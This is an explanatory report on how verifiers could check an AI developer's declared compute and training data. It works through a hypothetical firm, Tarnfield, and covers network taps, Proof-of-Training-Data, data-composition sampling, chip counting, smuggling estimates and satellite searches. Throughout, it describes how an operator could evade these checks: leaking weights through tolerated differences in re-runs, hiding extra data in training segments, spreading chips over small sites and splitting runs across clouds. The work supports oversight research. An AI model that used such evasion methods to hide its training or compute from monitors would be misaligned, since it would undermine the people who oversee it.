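Detectors that learn from examples of training have a similar weakness. Kimpson tested two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled all the declared work of reading users' prompts as training. The other correctly classified nearly all of that work but completely missed one disguised training run. A verifier should therefore test any detector on the operator's own declared work before relying on its published accuracy.

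### Network taps and on-chip meters

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier would later choose some hashes at random, and Tarnfield would have to supply the original data to a secure facility that repeats the work.

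These taps wouldn't stop Tarnfield from training a secret model, but they would make it harder to get the model out of the building. Inexact re-runs are a weakness here too, because an operator can hide information in any small differences the verifier accepts in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Requiring re-runs to match exactly would largely prevent this.

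Nobody has tested the device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The verifier would also have to make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

On-chip metering records a chip's work from inside the chip, as Shavit's snapshots and the telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari use do. It could be cheap and precise, but it needs firmware that the operator can't alter and that can prove it is running. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* reports that such firmware doesn't exist yet. Even with such firmware, Shavit expects that a determined state with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, so inspectors would still have to examine a sample of chips for physical damage.

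*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to get around this problem. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it builds signals from timing and memory use that remain informative even when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The tests still run on the operator's hardware, which *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* describes as a weakness.

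### Keeping the developer's secrets

Re-running is the hardest check for Tarnfield to accept, because it requires the weights and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes using a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Tarnfield would first hand over only hashes of the files. It would later load the files themselves into the cluster, which would check them against the hashes, re-run the chosen segments, and report only whether they passed.

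Rival states may be unable to agree on chips they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found no single technique that can rule out tampering by a powerful state during a chip's design and manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want to control what leaves the device. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without electronics, would give Tarnfield a copy of everything sent to the verifier. Tarnfield could then check that the verifier received only hashes.

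Electrical current probes can leak information about a model even though they never access its weights or data directly. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier work in which researchers reconstructed a model's design, and even its weights, from physical signals. Their own detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. A verifier could therefore discard the fastest-changing part of the signal before storing it, which should reveal less about Tarnfield's model with little loss in detection.

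## Checking training-data composition

Re-running part of a training run can show that Tarnfield's model learned from the tokens in the transcript, but not where those tokens came from or whether Tarnfield was right to describe 10% of them as licensed text. Before a verifier can check that figure, the verifier and Tarnfield have to agree on what it is a percentage of.

### A share of what?

Suppose Tarnfield trains a small model on web pages and licensed books. It collects 3 billion pages of about 1,000 tokens each, and a million books of about 100,000 tokens each. Two-thirds of the pages are duplicates, which Tarnfield deletes. It then trains on each remaining page once and each book four times, because it thinks the books are better written.

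| What Tarnfield counts | Books | Everything | Share of books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents collected | 1 million | 3,001 million | 0.03% |
| Documents left after deduplication | 1 million | 1,001 million | 0.1% |
| Tokens collected | 0.1 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 3% |
| Tokens left after deduplication | 0.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 9% |
| Tokens the model read in training | 0.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 29% |

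Every row is accurate, and the largest share is more than 800 times the smallest. Tarnfield could quote 29% to a customer who values good writing and 0.03% to a publisher who wants a higher fee.

Synthetic text adds another ambiguity. Suppose a second model rewrites the books as 0.6 trillion tokens of questions and answers, and Tarnfield's model trains on these once, raising the total to 2 trillion tokens. The data is 20% books and 30% synthetic if Tarnfield labels the new text by what produced it, but 50% books if it labels the text by where the content came from.

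For each source, the verifier should ask for the number of tokens left after deduplication and the number of training passes over them. Each source also needs labels for its origin and for whether a model generated the text. The verifier can then calculate whichever share of the training data a rule refers to.

### What the public summaries can hide

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for the public summary that the AI Act requires. Providers measure their data after filtering and before training, so repeats don't count. For text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Tarnfield, with 20 trillion tokens, could leave out nearly half of them and still tick the top box. The boxes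 for images are divided at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The Commission says providers don't have to disclose the exact mix.

Providers must also list the websites they scraped, but only the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. How much text this leaves out depends on how concentrated the data is. Suppose Tarnfield scraped 12 trillion tokens from 10 million domains, and the second-largest domain supplied half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. The million listed domains would then supply 86% of the text, leaving out 1.7 trillion tokens, or about 17 million books. A small company with the same pattern of sources would list 1,000 domains and leave out 55% of its text.

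The rule is better at exposing a single large source. In the same example, the list would include every domain that supplied more than about 720,000 tokens, or seven books. A pirate library that supplied 100 billion tokens would be among the top ten. To keep that much text off an honest list, Tarnfield would have to collect it from about 140,000 small sites.

Tarnfield could more easily get the books in a ready-made public dataset. Providers have to name such a dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of content. If Tarnfield's public datasets came to 4 trillion tokens, it could use one with 100 billion tokens of pirated books and describe it only in general terms. Providers may not split a dataset to get below 3%, but this one would already be small enough. For commercially licensed data, providers say only whether they have any and what type it is,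 such as text or images.

The AI Office may check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check individual works. A publisher that suspects Tarnfield of scraping an unlisted site can ask whether it did. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions, but they don't have to.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for published summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored five documents on up to 242 points: four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In the part of the form about scraped data, the Phi-4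 document had a statement that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

A good score means that the developer filled in the form clearly, which a developer that was carefully concealing something could also do. Bria AI, an image-model developer, got 95% for usefulness with a summary that describes only licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the form requires relatively little detail about such data, so an outsider has little to check.

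California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must publish the number of "data points" in their datasets, "which may be in general ranges". The law doesn't set the width of those ranges or define "data point", which could mean a token or a document. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, which is more than the EU requires for licensed data. They must also disclose whether the datasets include copyrighted material and whether they used synthetic data, but not what share of the data either makes up.

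xAI sued to block California's AI training-transparency law, despite its limited requirements. A federal judge refused in March to block the law while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The dispute is now before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in July supporting more transparency.

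### Sampling the documents

A verifier with access to the dataset can do much better than either form. Suppose Tarnfield declares that 2% of its documents are medical, and the verifier wants to estimate the true share to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. For a share p and a margin m, it needs a random sample of

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If p is 0.02 and m is 0.005, n is about 3,000 documents. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 3,000 are enough whether it contains 20 million documents or 20 billion. Checking a 60% share of web pages to within two percentage points takes about 2,300 documents.

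Sampling documents uniformly at random estimates the share of documents that contain a given type of data. To estimate its share of tokens, the verifier should draw random token positions and take the document around each one. Each draw is then a hundred times as likely to select a book of 100,000 tokens as a page of 1,000.

At two minutes each, 3,000 documents would take one person 100 hours to read. A classifier, a program that sorts documents by type, is faster but makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of medical documents that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of other documents that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose these are 95% and 98%. If 2% of the documents are medical, the classifier flags

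0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.9%

An honest report would look wrong by a factor of nearly two, because non-medical documents are so common that the 2% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the real finds. The verifier can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected estimate is (0.0386 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 2%. The correction increases the margin of error from 0.5 points to about 0.74, and getting it back to 0.5 would take a sample of about 6,600 documents.

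The verifier also must know the specificity accurately. If it is really 97%, the corrected share comes out at 3% instead of 2%, and a larger sample won't fix the error. Published error rates may not hold for Tarnfield's data, so the verifier should measure them on documents in that dataset that people have already labelled.

A person could instead read only the flagged documents. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 116 of them, 57 of them medical. Dividing 57 by the sensitivity gives 60, or 2% of the sample, and the margin of error returns to about half a percentage point. This takes four hours of reading rather than 100, and the estimate no longer depends on the specificity.

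### When the declared share is zero

The same sample is nearly useless for showing that something is absent. If one passage in a million comes from a pirated book, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including at least one. Tarnfield's dataset has 20 billion passages, so one in a million would be 20,000 passages, or about 200 books.

If the verifier finds no pirated text in a sample of 3,000 passages, it can be 95% confident that pirated text makes up less than 0.1% of the data. But 0.1% of Tarnfield's data is 20 billion tokens, or 200,000 books. The tolerance suggested earlier for a source the developer says it didn't use was 1 billion tokens, or one passage in 20,000. The verifier would have to sample about 60,000 passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one from a source of that size.

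If only one passage in a million is relevant, the verifier would have to draw 3 million passages, and the classifier would make an unmanageable number of mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of ordinary passages, it will flag 60,000 of them along with the three relevant ones.

To find rare content, the verifier should search the whole dataset for particular works. This is feasible for exact phrases. In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu and colleagues built a searchable index of 5 trillion tokens, a quarter of what Tarnfield used. The verifier could search the data that matches Tarnfield's commitment for sentences from a list of known pirated books. Tarnfield could defeat an exact search by having a model paraphrase the books first, and the search would also miss any book not on the list.

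All of these checks apply to the dataset that Tarnfield hands over. It could hand over a clean one and train on another.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their procedure relies on the fact that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that this effect then fades.

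The verifier can measure how much a model has memorised a passage using the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. Memorisation is the average loss on text that the developer kept out of training, minus the loss on the passage. Suppose the held-out text has an average loss of 3.0 at two consecutive checkpoints. If the passage's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.8 between them, its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on the passage in that interval.

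The procedure starts before training. The developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes with a short random number to get a seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes the dataset, the order changes too and won't match the model's checkpoints, so the developer can't train on one dataset and then construct another that would explain the same model. After training, the verifier runs the following checks.

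1. It confirms that the last checkpoint is the declared model, and recalculates the seed, the starting weights and the data order.
2. For each segment between two checkpoints, it takes about 1% of the passages and measures how much their memorisation jumped. Passages from that segment should show a bigger jump than passages from elsewhere in the dataset.
3. It estimates how many of the declared passages the developer could have skipped.
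4. It looks for sudden changes in the loss on held-out text, and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
5. It re-runs the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and accepts the transcript if the results are close enough.

The verifier can estimate how many passages Tarnfield skipped because a passage the model never read behaves like held-out text. Suppose 10% of held-out passages have jumps below a certain value. If Tarnfield skipped half of the passages it declared for a segment, at least 5% of the declared passages should also have jumps below that value. If only 1% do, Tarnfield could have skipped at most about a tenth of them.

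Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They simulated developers who joined two separate runs together or invented checkpoints between real ones, and the memorisation check detected both. It also distinguished honest segments from segments where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. For the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the estimate of skipped data was too imprecise to be useful. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for models of Tarnfield's size, but the largest model they tested had less than a thousandth of the parameters of Tarnfield's main model.

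Undeclared data is harder to catch. In one test, the memorisation check missed 5% of extra computer code added to a single segment, because the verifier can only test passages it knows about. However, the weights moved further in that segment than in neighbouring ones, and re-running it revealed the difference. A developer could hide the larger movement by skipping an equal amount of declared data, or possibly by temporarily lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight update).

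Suppose Tarnfield's transcript has 10,000 segments of 2 billion tokens each, and Tarnfield secretly adds 100 billion tokens of pirated books by making 1,000 of the segments 5% larger. Re-running 30 random segments has a 96% chance of including at least one of the altered segments. If Tarnfield adds only 200 books, all in one segment, random re-runs will almost certainly miss them. The procedure's designers accept that it can't yet detect small-scale copyright violations.

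The checks before re-running use about 1.3% of the original training compute. For Tarnfield's main model, they would take a verifier with 1,000 H100s about two months.

A developer that receives its data in large batches can calculate a new seed for each one, but the procedure doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data as it trains. This is a growing problem because developers now do much of their later training this way. Tarnfield could prove what data it used in the first stage of training and leave the later data unproven. The seed also has to exist before training starts, so a regulator can't apply the full procedure to already-trained models.

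### Testing the finished model

If the developer kept no transcript or won't share one, the verifier can look for traces of the data in the model. Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular passage, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well.

Membership inference works poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most did barely better than guessing. Such models are trained on each passage only once or a few times, and much of the text resembles other text in their training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues tested models with up to a billion parameters using a method that takes much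 more computation because it involves training many comparison models. In practical settings, given one passage the model had been trained on and one it hadn't, this method would pick the right one less than 70% of the time.

Combining weak results from thousands of passages can help, since random errors average out. But the verifier needs comparable text that was certainly not in the model's training data. If the suspect articles date from 2023 and the comparison articles from 2026, the model may predict the older ones better only because more of its training data covers their subjects. Duan and colleagues found that such differences explained some earlier successes.

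Before putting its articles online, a publisher can hide one of 1,000 random codes in the text so that it can later test whether a model was trained on the articles. The test measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 codes. If the model never saw the articles, the hidden code has a one in 1,000 chance of being the best predicted, so the publisher knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If another code is predicted better, the developer may still have used the articles but filtered out the hidden one or used each article only once.

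The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can be used to estimate the shares of different kinds of text in the data it was built from. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair, so the order of the merges depends on the mix of text. Suppose the text contains only English and German and, with invented figures, that "th" appears 30 times per 1,000 letters in English and twice in German, while "ch" appears 5 times in English and 25 times in German. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ch", more than about 48% of the text must have been English. Tens of thousands of merges together can give a precise estimate.

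In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase and colleagues recovered known mixtures of languages, programming languages and other sources with high precision in controlled tests. They also estimated that 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's was code. They had no access to OpenAI's data, and nobody outside the company can say how accurate these estimates are.

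The tokenizer's training data can also differ from the model's. Tarnfield could honestly declare that 15% of its training data is code while using a tokenizer that someone else trained mostly on code. A dishonest developer could easily train its tokenizer on a misleading mix. A mismatch found by this method is a good reason to ask the developer about it, but the method can't detect a source as small as 100 billion tokens of books.

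### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Developers could also prove facts about their data without showing it to anyone. One way is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents secret and signs a statement of which program it ran. The verifier would supply a program that adds up the tokens from each source, Tarnfield would run it on the committed dataset, and the chip would sign the result.

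*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that hardware of this kind can guarantee that a program fetched data from a certain source, but not that the data is correct. If Tarnfield has labelled pirated books as licensed, the chip will sign a total that counts them as licensed.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu et al., 2024) describes a different way to attest to the proportion of training data with a given property, such as the proportion of women in a set of census records. The verifier first tries to infer the proportion from the model and, because this test can be wrong, backs it up with slower cryptographic checks. The experiments used small models and datasets, and error rates on census records are weak evidence of how well the test would work on trillions of tokens of web text.

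A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs, and it needs no trusted chip. Tarnfield could use one to prove that training on the committed dataset, from the declared starting weights, produces exactly this model. Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof typically takes far less compute than repeating the computation, and that the chance of forging one is negligible under standard assumptions. The verifier would therefore need no acceptance distance and have practically no false alarms.

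The difficulty is the time needed to produce the proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. In *zkDL* (2023), Sun and colleagues needed less than a second per step for a simpler network of the same size. Tarnfield's main model has 130,000 times as many parameters. Even if the time grew only in proportion to parameters, proving one step would take a day and a half at the *zkDL* rate and nearly four years at the Abbaszadeh rate. Training steps for a model this large also use millions of tokens, and a full run has hundreds of thousands of steps. For models of this size, verifiers will have to rely on samples and re-runs unless proofs become vastly faster to produce.

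### Withheld, added and relabelled data

A reporter can cheat on composition by refusing to show some of its declared data, by training on data it never declared, or by giving real data a false label.

| Method | Reporter withholds declared data | Reporter adds undeclared data | Reporter relabels data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sampling | Shows how much is missing | Misses it | Catches it if an outsider can check the source |
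| Proof-of-Training-Data | Cannot check the affected segments | Catches large additions, misses small ones | Misses it |
| Membership inference | Still works if the verifier has its own copy of the text | Gives a weak hint, if the verifier guesses which text to test | Cannot tell licensed use from unlicensed |
| Tokenizer analysis | Still works | Shows only big changes in language or code | Shows only false labels for language or code |
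| Attested count | Fails, because the data no longer matches the commitment | Misses it, unless the chip also attests the training | Misses it |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Still works, because the verifier never sees the data | Catches it, but only in very small models so far | Misses it |

Withholding is the easiest of these to penalise. Suppose 2% of the documents in a sample are medical and Tarnfield says it can't produce another 5%. The true share could then be anywhere from 2% to 7%, and the verifier should use whichever end is worse for Tarnfield. Otherwise a developer could benefit from failing to produce its most damaging documents. Properly recorded deletions, as described earlier, are an exception.

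Even a perfect proof of training would not reveal relabelling, so the verifier still has to ask publishers whether they licensed the passages. It can use a much smaller sample if it draws only from passages that Tarnfield labels as licensed. If half a percent of Tarnfield's data is pirated books under that label, they make up one in twenty of its licensed passages. A sample of 60 licensed passages would then have a 95% chance of including at least one pirated passage, compared with about 600 passages needed from the whole dataset. Publishers have good reason to answer, but one in a dispute with Tarnfield might deny a licence it had granted, so the verifier should also ask to see the contract.

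## Searching for chips and training runs left out of the report

Suppose all 76,000 accelerators on Tarnfield's list are genuine, but the list leaves out a building with another 20,000 H100s. An inspector who draws 300 serial numbers from the list would find all 300 chips whether or not the other building existed. Checking all 76,000 wouldn't reveal the building either, because the inspector would still be checking only listed chips. To find the unlisted ones, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't start from Tarnfield's declaration.

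### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed a weapons programme because they had routine access only to the material Iraq declared and the places where it was kept. During the 1980s the IAEA regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and confirmed that the declared material was there. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The programme employed thousands of people, but inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere.

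In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close this gap. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at short notice and wipe surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA also began to judge each state as a whole, checking whether its declarations are consistent with its imports, its scientists' publications, satellite images and tips from other governments.

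The IAEA still depends on others for some discoveries. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later judged was very likely a secret reactor. The agency received details only in 2008, from the United States. Syria had not brought the Additional Protocol into force, so this case is a weak test of the newer system.

An AI verifier could also judge Tarnfield as a whole. If Tarnfield declares 100,000 H100-equivalents but has bought cooling equipment for 120,000, it should have to explain why. Baker and colleagues suggest using information from suppliers, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. They also suggest adopting the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its design, to make sure a declared data centre has no hidden room full of chips.

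### Counting from the factory

A verifier can also start with the number of chips that factories made and do two subtractions:

chips made − chips sold = chips that should be in the makers' warehouses

chips sold − chips destroyed − chips declared by owners = chips missing

Suppose the makers produced a million chips and sold 950,000. The verifier should find 50,000 in their warehouses. If recyclers destroyed 10,000 of the chips sold and owners declare 915,000, then 25,000 are missing. Tarnfield may have 20,000 of them, but the calculation can't show who has them or where they are. If the production figure is 2.5% too high, there may be no missing chips.

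Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from Epoch AI to show how many chips such a count could cover today. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for its world totals.

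A verifier who knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI had located the buildings that held only 15% of the 20.2 million, but that figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database of located sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden.

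Nobody knows the world total accurately enough to find one company's missing chips by subtraction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its figures on revenues, prices and analysts' estimates, and the top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. The interval for the world total is probably narrower, because errors for different chips partly cancel. But even a 2% error would be 400,000 chips, four times Tarnfield's fleet and 500 times the tolerance of 800 H100s suggested earlier for one operator.

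Data centre inventories would also miss chips in transit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If each took a month to reach a data centre, about 670,000 H100-equivalents would be in transit at any moment. To count them, the verifier would have to collect the senders' lists for the same day as the inventories.

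Matching serial numbers avoids most of these errors, which is the main argument for a chip registry. Reconciliation also works better for one buyer than for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed about 86,000. An inspector could ask Megaspeed where the other 50,000 or so are, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them.

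Customs records allow a similar comparison, because a shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records also differ for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third country, so the gap is a reason to examine particular shipments.

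### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers may have supplied more than legal sellers did.

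One of the estimate's two methods starts with indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This second adjustment affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the smuggling, within a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

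The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It gives a middle estimate of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. Both inputs come largely from journalists' interviews with dealers, who may exaggerate.

Other researchers have produced figures of a similar size. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI reports that a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS method.

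Even the best-documented cases leave much unknown. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case arranged orders for $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China (AP, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Public trade and corporate records reveal much less. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used them to trace 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value of the orders in the Super Micro case. It says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

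### Finding the buildings

Smuggled or undeclared chips still turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. It usually knows the rough location beforehand from news or building permits, and it sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating.

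Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. The table shows their findings and how long each site, running at 40% utilisation, would take to train a model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | If the operator hides it | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
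|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large, conspicuous site | Difficult to hide, but possible | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | May escape | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Likely to escape | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost certain to escape | 8 years |

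Cooling equipment reveals a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents because buildings that small rarely have so much cooling. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Better cameras wouldn't distinguish it from those buildings, because the equipment is the same.

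There is little evidence for the 10-megawatt limit. It comes from a single image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that someone who tried harder might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may already do so. Some data centres above the limit may also be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

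Tarnfield's 20,000 hidden H100s would draw 28 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, so a satellite search has a good chance of finding them if they are all in one building. If Tarnfield spread them over 20 buildings, each building's chips would draw 1.4 megawatts, well below the limit.

Electricity records can expose a site that looks ordinary from above. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, whereas most businesses use less after closing time. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also run around the clock, so a steady load of 10 megawatts stands out but doesn't show that the site is used for AI. At 1 megawatt the site resembles a large hospital or a cold store, and at 100 kilowatts it is one of millions of similar customers. The verifier also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a government can forbid.

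An operator can avoid the electricity company by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so a site missed by one may still show up in the other. That is reasonable for sites nobody is hiding, but both methods can miss chips hidden inside a working factory, because the factory's normal operations seem to explain the heat and the electricity use.

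Ground sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling equipment, even when it is underground. They only work close to a site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic helps little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Some analysts also worry about data centers on the seabed, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train frontier models.

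### Runs on rented chips

A training run can go unreported even when every chip is recorded. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. The engineers reportedly planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. An inspector counting chips at those data centres could have found every chip in place without detecting the training.

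The cloud company is best placed to know who used its chips. Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", means checking a customer's legal identity, ultimate owners and source of money before renting it a large amount of computing power. This check doesn't depend on the size of the building, so it could reveal a training run too small for satellites to detect. But a customer can hide behind a front company, and a cloud company may not check a high-paying customer carefully. The check also doesn't cover chips that the cheat owns. Only two of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer identification.

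A customer can also split a run among several cloud companies. Suppose each company must report any customer that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If a customer spreads 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over 12 companies, each supplies about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and none has to report the customer. The verifier could set the reporting threshold much lower and add up the compute used by all accounts with the same owner. If the customer uses a different front company for each account, the verifier has to look for other links between the accounts, such as a shared source of payment.

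Splitting a run across sites is technically harder, because chips in different places have to exchange results over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expect advances in distributed training to let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out a large run together, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centres. For declared sites, they suggest limiting the connections instead. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an outside link that can carry answers to users but is too slow for training updates.

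### People who know

A secret site needs people to build and run it, and any of them might report it. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 50 such people has a 64% chance of being reported that year. With five people, the chance is 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect fewer leaks from smaller sites. But a training run also needs researchers, and it may need almost as many even if its chips fit into a smaller building.

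Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work and can test many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. The verifier could interview Tarnfield's engineers separately about where they worked and which models they trained, then compare their answers. Potential whistleblowers need legal protection and a way to reach the verifier without their employer knowing. If the employer is a state, they may also need a safe country to move to. The 2% in the example could easily be close to zero in a state that punishes whistleblowers' families.

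Iraq shows both the value of informants and the danger of believing them too readily. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted to a plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting. A few years later, an Iraqi engineer in Germany invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the United States used it to argue for the 2003 invasion. A tip about Tarnfield's second building should therefore lead to an inspection before anyone accuses Tarnfield.

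### Whether detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor a declared chip whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. They can also still track new chips, because a handful of factories make them. But smaller hidden sites are harder to distinguish from other buildings.

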